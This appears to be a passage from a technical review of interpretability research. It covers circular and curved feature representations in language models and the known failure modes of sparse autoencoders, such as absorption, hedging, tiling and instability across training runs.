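Prieto and colleagues have a rival account, in which the circle comes from twelve separate yes-or-no features, one per month, rather than a single two-dimensional feature. On this account, correlations between the months push their directions towards a common plane. In Wikipedia, for example, January appears more often with December and February than with August. Principal component analysis of the raw word lists, with no neural network involved, already puts the twelve months in a circle, and an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions learned the same circle. The direction for "Christmas" lies near that for "December", so either word supports the other. If a text mentions all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel, because directions spread evenly around a circle add up to about zero.

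The number of dimensions in the layer also affects the arrangement. In a smaller experiment with 12 artificial features correlated like the months of the year, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, and in pairs of opposite directions when it had six to ten. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own dimension.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle mathematically. They started from simple word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from how often words occur near each other. The inner product of two word vectors approximates

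M_ij ≈ log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. M_ij is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and negative if they do so less often.

Suppose M is 1 for each season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) for winter, spring, summer and autumn have exactly these inner products, so the seasons form a square. More generally, Karkada and colleagues proved that if M depends only on how far apart two words are in a cycle, each principal component of the vectors is a sine or cosine wave around the cycle. The slowest pair of waves makes the circle, and faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. For an association that decays exponentially with distance, and many evenly spaced words, the nth wave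 has an amplitude proportional to

1 / √(1 + (πnσ)²)

where σ is the distance over which the association decays, in units of half the cycle. If it decays over three months, σ is 0.5, the second wave is 0.56 times as large as the first, and the third is 0.39 times as large. The months therefore don't lie on a flat circle, and a two-dimensional plot hides part of their arrangement.

The predicted shapes closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models. They also persisted when the researchers deleted every sentence that named two months, as long as the embeddings had a moderate number of dimensions. The circle therefore doesn't require direct correlations between the names of months. Many other words vary with the time of year, so December and January still resemble each other through words such as "snow".

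*Not All Language Model Features* and the data-based accounts address partly different questions. Language statistics can explain why a circle forms, and an intervention can show whether the model uses it. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the statistical account of months to other symmetries, including those of a sphere, and uses it to explain why stars and other celestial objects form a spherical arrangement in language models.

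A circle can also form without any correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, with every pair of numbers equally common. The network still arranged the numbers in circles, because it represented the sines and cosines that the addition requires. Prieto and colleagues call such features value-coding because each stores a quantity, whereas presence-coding features indicate whether something is present. Accuracy was 94 per cent when only the value-coding directions were kept, and fell to 3 per cent when they were removed.

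### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If the circle stores a quantity, points between Monday and Tuesday should also have a meaning. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but concluded that they don't represent time of day.

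Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by a similar amount. Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction that separated late from early times, outside the circle's plane, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Llama represents time of day mostly at right angles to the circle of days.

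They also tested prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the days. This fits neither account very well. Moving along a continuous ring would put the activation between the two days, and so would adding equal amounts of two separate day features.

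In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered and seemed to fill the gaps between days. To find out why, the researchers replaced the day at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together. Removing that common shift reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius and left seven distinct clusters.

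Finally, Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) had reported smooth changes, but they intervened close to the output, where little computation remains. When Gupta and colleagues used the same prompts at layer 2, they found steps again. The pattern weakened when they excluded the output scores for the names of the days, so part of it comes from those scores. Together, the tests make a good case for seven states arranged in a circle. But days are already discrete, so the result may not extend to continuous quantities such as colour or length.

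### Counting characters along a curve

The number of characters in a line is a better candidate for a continuous quantity. As described earlier, changing the line length that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would report did not move its line breaks, so the model must represent the count it uses for line breaks in another form. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count.

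Haiku adds up the lengths of the tokens in the line and represents the total as a position on a curve that bends through a few dimensions of the activation space. A straight line would need only one dimension, but 46 and 47 would be so close together on it that a little interference could make them hard to tell apart. Giving every count its own direction would avoid this but use many more dimensions. A rippled curve separates nearby counts better than a straight line and needs fewer dimensions than separate directions. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, each faster wave lets a linear probe distinguish values that are closer together.

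Attention heads then compare the count with the width of earlier lines by, in effect, rotating one curve against the other. In a simplified version, each character is 2 degrees on a circle, so a count of 40 is at 80 degrees and a line width of 50 is at 100. If a head rotates the count by 20 degrees before taking the inner product, the two line up and the score reaches its maximum of 1. The head therefore responds most strongly when ten characters remain. At a count of 30, the score is still cos 20° = 0.94, so this head alone gives only a rough estimate. With 4 degrees per character and a rotation of 40 degrees, the score at a count of 30 drops to cos 40° = 0.77, which separates it better from a count of 40. Several heads with different rotations together locate the end of the line more precisely.

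The last step compares the space left on the line with the length of the next word. If four characters remain and the next word has six, the model should start a new line. The model represents the two quantities along roughly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary separates the cases in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't, and a linear readout can make the decision. The team supported this account with interventions and with character sequences that disrupt the count. The model appears to compute with the geometry itself here, unlike in the case of the months.

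### Choosing what to look for

A curve is compatible with the idea that activations are sums of feature directions. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes the part of an activation that represents a quantity z as

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

Each u is a fixed direction and each f is a function of the same quantity. For a circle, the two functions are the cosine and sine of an angle. The formula has the same form as the earlier sum over features, but its terms can't vary independently. If Monday is at (1, 0), setting the first coordinate to zero gives the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any day. Someone who treated the two coordinates as separate features could read both correctly and still produce a meaningless activation by changing only one.

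An ordinary probe tries to predict a variable z itself, such as a song's release year. Modell's probe instead searches for the functions of z that a linear readout can predict best, then finds the directions that represent them. Applied to Llama 2 7B's representations of about 29,500 songs, films and books, it found a curve for the years 1950 to 2020 on which the decades were approximately linearly separable. Steering along the curve influenced the release years the model gave, which is evidence that the model uses the curve. It doesn't show whether every point between two years has its own meaning.

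| What the model represents | What to look for | Risk of looking for something simpler |
|---|---|---|
| a property that varies on its own | a direction | |
| properties that tend to occur together | their directions and the subspace they share | steering one of them changes the others unexpectedly |
| a few states in a cycle, such as days | a plane and the positions of the states in it | changing one coordinate alone gives no valid state |
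| a quantity with many values, such as line length | a curve and the subspace that contains it | a single direction blurs neighbouring values |

The choice is harder when nobody knows in advance which features belong together. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose finding the groups from the matrix F = WWᵀ, where each column of W is a feature direction. In their example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, while heads and tails are opposite directions on a third axis. F stretches every vector in the plane by 1.5 and every vector along the axis by 2, so it separates the two groups regardless of feature order. Dividing a feature's squared length by its group's factor also gives its capacity from the previous section, which is 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each in the opposite pair.

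The method requires the feature directions, which are unknown in a language model. It also doesn't show whether a shared subspace reflects a relationship between the features. French, dogs and poems formed the same triangle in the previous section only because three features had to fit into two dimensions. Distinguishing that triangle from rock, paper and scissors takes information beyond the angles, such as how often the features occur together or how moving an activation from one corner to another changes the output.

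## How sparse autoencoders look for features, and where they go wrong

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of directions by reconstructing a model's activations, so nobody has to name the features in advance. Researchers hope that each latent, or dictionary entry, will match one feature of the model. But training scores a dictionary on how accurately it reconstructs activations and how few latents are active, not on that match, and several kinds of wrong dictionary score better than the right one.

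### From an activation to latents and back

The encoder turns an activation h into a list of latent values,

z = σ(Uh + b)

and the decoder turns that list into a rebuilt activation,

ĥ = Dz + c

Each row of U is a direction along which the encoder measures h, b holds one offset per latent, and σ is usually a ReLU. Each column of D is the direction that one latent adds to the rebuilt activation, and it serves as an estimate of a feature direction. The vector c is a constant. Researchers usually give D many more columns than h has dimensions, because they expect the layer to represent more features than it has dimensions.

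In the earlier layer, French is at (0.97, 0.26) and dogs at (0.26, 0.97), 60 degrees apart. An ideal SAE would have these two vectors as the columns of D. The rows of U would have to be (1.12, −0.30) and (−0.30, 1.12) to measure each feature without interference from the other. A French text about a dog produces the activation (1.23, 1.23). The encoder outputs 1 for both latents, and the decoder adds the two columns of D to recover the activation.

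In the original recipe, training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

where the first term is the reconstruction error and λ sets the price of latent activity. Without the second term, the dictionary could simply contain the positive and negative direction of every neuron. It would rebuild all activations perfectly without finding a single feature. The penalty makes this solution more expensive: a French text costs 0.97 + 0.26 = 1.23 with the neuron directions but only 1 with the French direction. The columns of D need a fixed length for this to work, because otherwise training could make the latent values tiny and the columns long. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each latent's penalty by the length of its column, which has the same effect.

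The penalty also makes active latents too weak. If a latent's correct value is 1, the loss (1 − z)² + λz is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2, so λ = 0.2 gives 0.9. Gated SAEs avoid this by computing separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is, and by penalising only the first computation. According to Shi and colleagues, though, most of the improvement from gating came from better directions, and only a small part from correcting the values.

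Other designs change how training limits latent activity. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latent values for each activation. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. A Matryoshka SAE must also rebuild the activation using only the first part of its dictionary.

### Why latents do not count features

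Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They called a latent dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

The number of live latents can't be the layer's number of features, because it varies with the dictionary's size and training method even when the layer stays the same. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports that up to 90 per cent of the latents in very large TopK dictionaries died when nothing prevented it. Adding a loss that trains dead latents on the remaining error, and giving the encoder a better starting point, reduced this to 7 per cent in a dictionary with 16 million latents for GPT-4. Whether a latent counts as dead also depends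 on the sample, so a latent for something that occurs once in 50 million tokens would usually be counted as dead.

Each Claude dictionary used fewer than 300 latents per token on average and explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The unexplained part may contain features that have no latent, so the number of live latents could underestimate the number of features. It could also overestimate it if latents overlap in what they represent. Many probably do, according to the release notes for Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

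*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes what happens when a dictionary's size differs from the number of concepts at the chosen level of detail. If the dictionary has too few latents, it has to omit some concepts or represent several with one latent. If it has too many, some latents die or several represent the same concept. This helps explain the errors below, but it doesn't help anyone choose a dictionary size, because the right number of latents is unknown and depends on the level of detail.

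### One feature split into many latents

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B that has one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase l and another for tokens starting with a capital L. This kind of splitting does little harm, since both latents have a clear meaning. It is also easy to detect, because a probe that combines the two latents recognises the letter much better than a probe limited to one of them.

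A split might mean that the model distinguishes the two cases, but the training objective can also cause splits where there is nothing to distinguish. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) generated artificial activations from two round clouds of points, so the only thing to find was which cloud a point belonged to. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents still had a lower total loss than the best dictionary with two, and more data wouldn't change this result. Shi and colleagues add that the clouds had 100 dimensions and that the random dictionary had the lower loss at every penalty weight tested up to about 7.

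A sparse autoencoder can lower its average loss by adding a latent that represents only chance variation. Suppose each data point is the centre of one of two clouds plus Gaussian noise in every direction. Two latents can rebuild the centres but not the noise. Let s be the noise along some direction at right angles to both centres, and add a latent with value z for that direction. The squared error along it changes from s² to (s − z)², and the sparsity penalty adds λz. With a ReLU, the encoder can set z = s − λ/2 whenever s is above λ/2 and zero otherwise, so the total loss falls by (s − λ/2)² each time the latent is active. Gaussian noise occasionally exceeds any given threshold, so the latent lowers the average loss for every λ.

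Makelov and colleagues saw similar splitting in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, where the model must complete a sentence with the name that isn't repeated ("Anna" rather than "Tom"). The repeated name comes either first or second in the opening clause. Their SAEs spread this binary property over ten or more latents, each active on a small group of prompts with no obvious common meaning. The groups were more similar across training runs and datasets than expected by chance, so they aren't just an accident of one run. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the property may not belong in the best sparse description of the model's state, in which case the split would not be an error. Settling this would require showing that the latents have different effects on the model, and Shi and colleagues found no study that does.

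### Large features crowd out small ones

Squared error gives most weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, whether or not the model depends on them. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE that used 593 latents around one such direction, even though changing the activation along it at any token after the first barely affected the model's output. Another SAE, trained to limit how much its reconstructions changed later activations and the model's output, used only two latents there.

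SAEs can also make the opposite error and miss something small that matters. Makelov and colleagues found that one attention head in GPT-2 Small represents both the repeated name (Tom) and the other name (Anna), and that removing either changes the model's preference between the two by about the same amount. Their SAEs had latents for many individual names in Anna's role but for few in Tom's. The vectors for Anna's role were slightly longer, and as the researchers shortened them, the SAEs had latents for more names in Tom's role. Someone who looked only at the original latents would have wrongly concluded that the head hardly represents the repeated name.

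### A general latent with exceptions

After splitting, the latents together still cover the whole concept. In absorption, the latent for a general concept stays inactive on some instances of that concept, and the latent for a more specific concept makes its contribution instead. Chanin and colleagues show why training favours absorption whenever one feature implies another.

Let feature 1 be "starts with S" and feature 2 "is the word *short*". Their directions w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and have length one. With probability p10 only feature 1 is active, so h = w₁. With probability p11 both are active, so h = w₁ + w₂. Feature 2 never occurs alone. Now consider the dictionaries

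u₁ = w₁ − δw₂, u₂ = w₂, D₁ = w₁, D₂ = w₂ + δw₁

where the u's are rows of the encoder, the D's are columns of the decoder, and δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 0, both latents match the features exactly.

For a word such as "sand", h = w₁ gives z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, and the decoder returns w₁. For "short", h = w₁ + w₂ gives z₁ = 1 − δ and z₂ = 1. The decoder returns

(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

so the reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The average penalty is

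p11(2 − δ) + p10

which falls as δ grows. With p10 = 0.20 and p11 = 0.05, it drops from 0.30 to 0.25. At δ = 1 the "starts with S" latent is completely inactive on "short", and the "short" latent supplies both directions.

This version leaves D₂ longer than the other columns, so it understates the sparsity penalty under absorption. Absorption still lowers the penalty when column length is counted. The penalty for "short" becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. The derivation compares only dictionaries of this form, as Shi and colleagues point out, so it doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs.

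Chanin and colleagues therefore also trained SAEs on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, each latent matched one of them. When one feature could occur only together with another, the general latent was active only when the specific feature was absent, as at δ = 1. A more realistic variant varied the strength of the general feature. When the specific feature was present, the general latent had a value of 0.22 at a strength of 1, 0.12 at 0.9 and 0 at 0.75. These values fit the derivation with δ = 0.78, since 1 − 0.78 = 0.22 and 0.9 − 0.78 = 0.12. The specific latent contributes a fixed 0.78 to the general feature, and the general latent makes up any remainder. Weaker absorption appeared even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time.

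### The latent that skips "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in the language model Gemma 2 2B by prompting it for the first letters of words. One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean it was active on all such words and no others. But it was inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe on the same activation detects the S.

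A latent for "short" and its variants was active there instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the S latent's similarity. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the S latent normally is on the words that activate it, so the two contributed similar amounts along the probe's direction.

Removing this latent's contribution lowered the correct letter's score relative to the other letters' average by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of this latent's direction that lay along the probe. The model was therefore using first-letter information contained in the dictionary's latent for "short".

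They then counted such cases in hundreds of SAEs. A token counted as absorbed if the probe detected its first letter, the latents for that letter were all inactive, and one other latent, pointing partly along the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including some for Llama and Qwen models. Average rates reached about 35 per cent and were higher in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. The count misses cases in which several latents absorb the letter together or the letter's own latent is still weakly active. But they set the thresholds by hand and give no estimate of how often the method counts a case wrongly. The method also stops working after layer 17, by which point attention has moved the first-letter information to the last token.

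Absorption is a serious problem when a latent is used as a detector. A French latent could miss French recipes because a recipe latent already contains the French direction. The usual check, looking at the inputs that activate the latent most, can't reveal this because the missed texts aren't among them. None of the SAEs for Gemma matched a linear probe at recognising first letters. But a probe needs labelled examples, so it can replace a latent only for concepts that someone already thought to look for.

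### Features merged into one latent

Small dictionaries tend to merge features that occur together. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging in later work that Shi and colleagues review. Suppose one latent has to represent French, and a fifth of French texts also contain slang, which never appears in other texts. Slang has its own direction, perpendicular to French, but no latent. If the French latent has the value 1 for every French text and points exactly along French, the average squared error per French text is 0.2, all of it from slang. If its direction becomes French plus 0.2 times slang, the error falls to 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Training therefore adds some slang to the French latent. Unlike absorption, hedging comes from minimizing the reconstruction error, so removing the sparsity penalty would not help.

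Enlarging the dictionary reduces hedging, but the first-letter experiments showed that it tends to increase absorption.

Setting the wrong number of active latents can also cause merging. If 20 features are active but the SAE can use only ten latents, it can recover some of what the other ten features contribute by mixing correlated features. Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found such mixtures when the number was too low, and degenerate mixtures when it was too high. They concluded that many commonly used SAEs have too few active latents. In the first-letter experiments, latents in SAEs with few active latents were usually right when active but missed many words, while those in SAEs with many active latents had the reverse problem.

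Fewer active latents per token can also concentrate activity in a handful of latents. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs with dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents. The ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8 per cent of the total activity on an input, and over 30 per cent in some dictionaries. This share tended to be higher in sparser SAEs. The latents with the largest shares were also harder to interpret and more likely to have near-duplicates. An average over all latents hides this because it gives rarely active latents the same weight as those that contribute to almost every input. However, a latent with a large share of the activity doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the model.

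A merged latent can describe the network correctly, even when the features are separate in the data. As the toy models showed, a network may itself give correlated features nearly the same direction when it is short of dimensions. Finding out whether it did takes an experiment on the network, such as testing whether its later layers can respond to slang separately from French.

### Many latents along one curve

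Each latent has a single direction, so one latent can't represent a quantity that follows a circle or a curve. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, can rebuild any point on it. At 45 degrees, this takes two active latents with values of 0.71 each, so the penalty is 1.41λ. The circle can also be tiled with 36 latents spaced 10 degrees apart, which puts every point within 5 degrees of a latent. One active latent with a value of about 1 then rebuilds any point with a squared error below 0.01, and the penalty is only about λ. Limits on activity therefore favour tiling. Using 72 latents would cut the largest squared error to about a quarter, so no number of tiles is a natural stopping point.

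Shi and colleagues cite evidence from Bhalla and colleagues (2026) that SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B tile curves instead of providing a few directions that span them. With five kinds of SAE, results levelled off only when the number of latents far exceeded the number of dimensions each curve occupied.

A single tile can be easy to interpret and still be misleading. One latent might be active when a line has 40 to 45 characters, and the next when it has 45 to 50. Both would have accurate descriptions, but the dictionary would not show that they represent neighbouring values of one quantity, or that the model compares these values by rotating a curve. To change the count from 42 to 48, a researcher would have to switch one latent off and the other on. Tiles are less of a problem for the days of the week. If the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, as Gupta and colleagues' experiments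 suggest, seven latents could describe the states well and would miss only their arrangement.

### Making the first latents work alone

The main remedy for absorption is Matryoshka training. It divides the dictionary into nested groups, such as the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and all 16,000, and trains each group to reconstruct the activation by itself. If the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent comes later, the first group has to reconstruct the S direction without the "short" latent.

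To see the effect, we can add to the derivation above the error of a first group that contains only the "starts with S" latent. For "short", this group rebuilds (1 − δ)w₁ instead of w₁ + w₂, so its squared error is 1 + δ². The part of the loss that depends on δ is now p11(δ² − λδ), which is smallest at δ = λ/2 instead of δ = 1. With λ = 0.2, a tenth of the S direction is absorbed instead of all of it. This is only an illustration, because actual Matryoshka SAEs limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their values.

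Shi and colleagues report that Matryoshka training in Gemma 2 2B reduced the first-letter absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same average number of active latents, but lowered explained variance by two percentage points. In SAEBench, a public comparison of SAE designs, Matryoshka was the only design whose absorption didn't get worse as the dictionary grew, although the comparison evaluated each dictionary only once.

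This is a large improvement on a narrow test. First letters form an unusually clear hierarchy, because every word has exactly one and the letter is always more general than the word. In models trained on board games, where researchers know what the features should be, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs. The nested groups impose a hierarchy whether or not the model has one, so finding general latents in the first group and specific ones later isn't evidence that the model organises its concepts that way. The first group is also probably as prone to hedging as any other small dictionary.

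### When theory guarantees the true directions

The guarantees of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, like the others in the section on superposition, apply to reading feature values when the directions are already known. An SAE also has to find the directions, which is harder because several dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well.

A sparse autoencoder can learn the wrong latents even when two features are independent, if its dictionary has a spare latent. In the layer where the directions for French and dogs are 60 degrees apart, a French text about a dog incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 with the two true latents. A third latent along the sum of the two directions can reconstruct the same activation with a single value of 1.73. The encoder can activate this latent only when both features are present, and each of the other two only when its feature occurs alone. The reconstruction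 stays perfect and the penalty falls, so training would favour a latent for "French text about a dog", although the model represents the two properties separately.

The reduction in the penalty depends on how often the features occur together. If each occurs independently in 5 per cent of texts, both occur in one text in 400, and the third latent lowers the average penalty by less than 1 per cent. That latent would probably be more useful for another feature. But a dictionary with millions of latents has more available for such combinations.

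This helps explain why the known guarantees need features to be very sparse. Shi and colleagues report that Cui and colleagues (2025) worked out the best possible SAE for certain kinds of data and found that it recovers the true directions only under strict sparsity conditions. Tang and colleagues (2026) analysed SAEs and related methods together and found that the objective can leave the true directions undetermined, and that absorption and dead latents can result from the shape of its set of solutions. Low loss alone is therefore no evidence that a trained dictionary has found the model's own directions, though these results don't show that every dictionary is wrong.

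However, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that a variant of the SAE recovers the features if activations follow a particular statistical model. Liu (2026) proved recovery for a different problem, in which an algorithm chooses the inputs to a function and observes the outputs, instead of receiving a fixed collection of activations. To apply the first kind of guarantee to a language model, we would need to show that its activations fit the assumptions, at least closely enough. Hierarchies and curves are both reasons to doubt that they do. In a hierarchy, a general feature can be active every time a specific one is, no matter how rare the specific one is, just as every word that starts with "sh" also starts with S.

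## Whether the features found are stable and beat random controls

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can differ because one is larger, or only because they started from different random weights. If latents were the model's own features, a larger SAE would keep the smaller one's latents and add more, and different starting weights would change only the order of the latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call such units canonical, meaning that the set is unique (no other set would work), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity mainly on SAEs for GPT-2 Small with 768 to 98,304 latents.

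### Moving latents into a smaller dictionary

An SAE's output is a sum with one term per active latent, so researchers can add a latent from a large SAE to a small one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. The error falls if the small SAE lacked the latent's information and rises if it already had that information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice.

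A simple case shows when adding a latent from a large SAE to a small one reduces reconstruction error. Suppose an activation equals v, the unit direction of a latent in the large SAE. The closest latent in the small SAE has unit direction u, and the cosine similarity between u and v is c. The small SAE's best reconstruction from u alone is cu, with a squared error of 1 − c². Adding the large SAE's latent gives cu + v, with a squared error of c², so the addition helps only if c is below 0.71. Leask and colleagues found almost the same threshold experimentally in GPT-2, where adding latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the small SAE tended to lower the error. For two Gemma 2 2B SAEs the threshold was about 0.4, perhaps because several latents in the smaller SAE together covered directions that no single one matched.

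In a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in a dictionary with 768 latents. Adding such latents to the small dictionary lowered its squared error by almost 10 per cent, about half of the difference between the two dictionaries. One of them responds to "make sure", and its nearest latents in the small dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs that activate it, the small dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, twice the increase in the large dictionary.

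So the small dictionary is incomplete. But lower reconstruction error doesn't show that the added latents are features of the model. The latent in the previous section that represented only random noise also lowers this error.

### Latents that look like sums of other latents

Some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in a smaller one. The sparsity penalty could explain this, because it can favour a single latent for a combination such as "French text about a dog".

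Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. They applied it to the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries, with about four active per direction, and explained 55 per cent of the variance. The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for Android split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given descriptions of the parts and asked to pick the right latent from five, it was correct 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

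Chance can't explain this result, because in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5 per cent of another random direction. The meta-SAE's directions also resemble the latents of a small SAE trained directly on activations. Replacing each direction with the nearest of those latents, and retraining the meta-SAE's encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

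However, a model can give related features overlapping directions, as with Christmas and December. So "Einstein" may overlap with "scientist" even if the model has a separate feature for Einstein, and a meta-SAE would find the same parts either way. The 45 per cent that the meta-SAE didn't explain could be what is specific to him. One test would be to replace the Einstein direction inside GPT-2 with the sum of its parts. If the model still associated the text with relativity, the parts would be enough, but if it associated the text only with a famous German scientist, the remainder would matter. The meta-SAE experiments involved only the decoder's weights, so they can't show whether the parts are enough.

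Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives canonical units, and advise choosing the size to suit the task. When they used single latents to recognise concepts, the best size varied between datasets. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and their tests didn't include dictionaries with millions of latents.

### Training the same dictionary twice

The simplest test of uniqueness is to retrain an SAE with a different random seed, the number that determines its starting weights. Leask and colleagues matched two latents if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Between two GPT-2 dictionaries with 3,072 latents each, 94 per cent of latents had a match. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported much weaker agreement, finding that SAEs that differed only in their seed could learn substantially different features.

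The different matching rules probably explain little of the difference. Leask and colleagues let several latents match the same partner, while Paulo and Belrose paired each latent with exactly one. If one dictionary has three near-copies of a French latent and the other has one, all three match under the looser rule but only one does under the stricter rule. However, when Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) applied both rules to the same SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the two sets of matched latents had an overlap of 98 per cent.

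Dictionary size may matter more. With the looser rule and the same threshold, Gerasimov and colleagues found that a latent in a GPT-2 dictionary of 16,384 latents had a match in about 75 per cent of other runs. But they also used a different layer from Leask and colleagues, and a TopK SAE rather than one with a sparsity penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate size.

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is far above chance but still a loose standard for a match. It allows an angle of about 45 degrees between two latents, so about half of one latent's squared length can be perpendicular to the other. Two perpendicular latents can both match a third that lies halfway between them.

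### Unstable latents in recurring subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often individual latents recur across training runs, which an average agreement rate doesn't show. They trained 96 SAEs with different seeds, took each latent in one of them, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The researchers called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 per cent.

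| | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tokens that activate them | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Descriptions that mention a phrase | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Descriptions that mention a substring | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Effective number of dimensions they span, as a share of the layer's | 80–81% | 59–65% |

A language model described the latents from examples, and its descriptions suggest that unstable latents mostly detect details of spelling, capitalisation and punctuation. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable latents with 88 per cent accuracy.

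To compare how much stable and unstable latents matter, the researchers set random stable latents to zero and, separately, four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower activity. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction far more, and it raised GPT-2's prediction error far more when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. Stable latents therefore carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction.

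The unstable latents aren't just noise, though. A linear classifier that learned to separate unstable directions from the rest in one run did about equally well on another run. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also closely approximated those of other runs. This can happen when training finds the same subspace each time but divides it up differently. For example, suppose one run finds the perpendicular directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds

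(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

which are also perpendicular and of length one. The highest similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so nothing matches at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

The subspaces in GPT-2 are much larger than this. Their effective dimension is 59 to 65 per cent of 768, or about 450 to 500. A fixed subspace of that size contains roughly 60 per cent of a random direction's squared length, so some overlap between runs is unavoidable. The classifier is better evidence, because it distinguishes unstable directions from the others in the same dictionary.

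Latents can also be unstable even when the model has individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations from known features that occupied a low-dimensional subspace. SAEs recovered the subspace but not the separate features. A stable latent can still be wrong, because every run has the same training objective. If absorption lowers the loss, it can recur whatever the starting weights are.

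Agreement between runs can also come from the experimental set-up. Shi and colleagues report that Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that archetypal SAEs, a design that had seemed unusually stable, had no stability advantage when runs started independently. The earlier runs had all started from the same dictionary.

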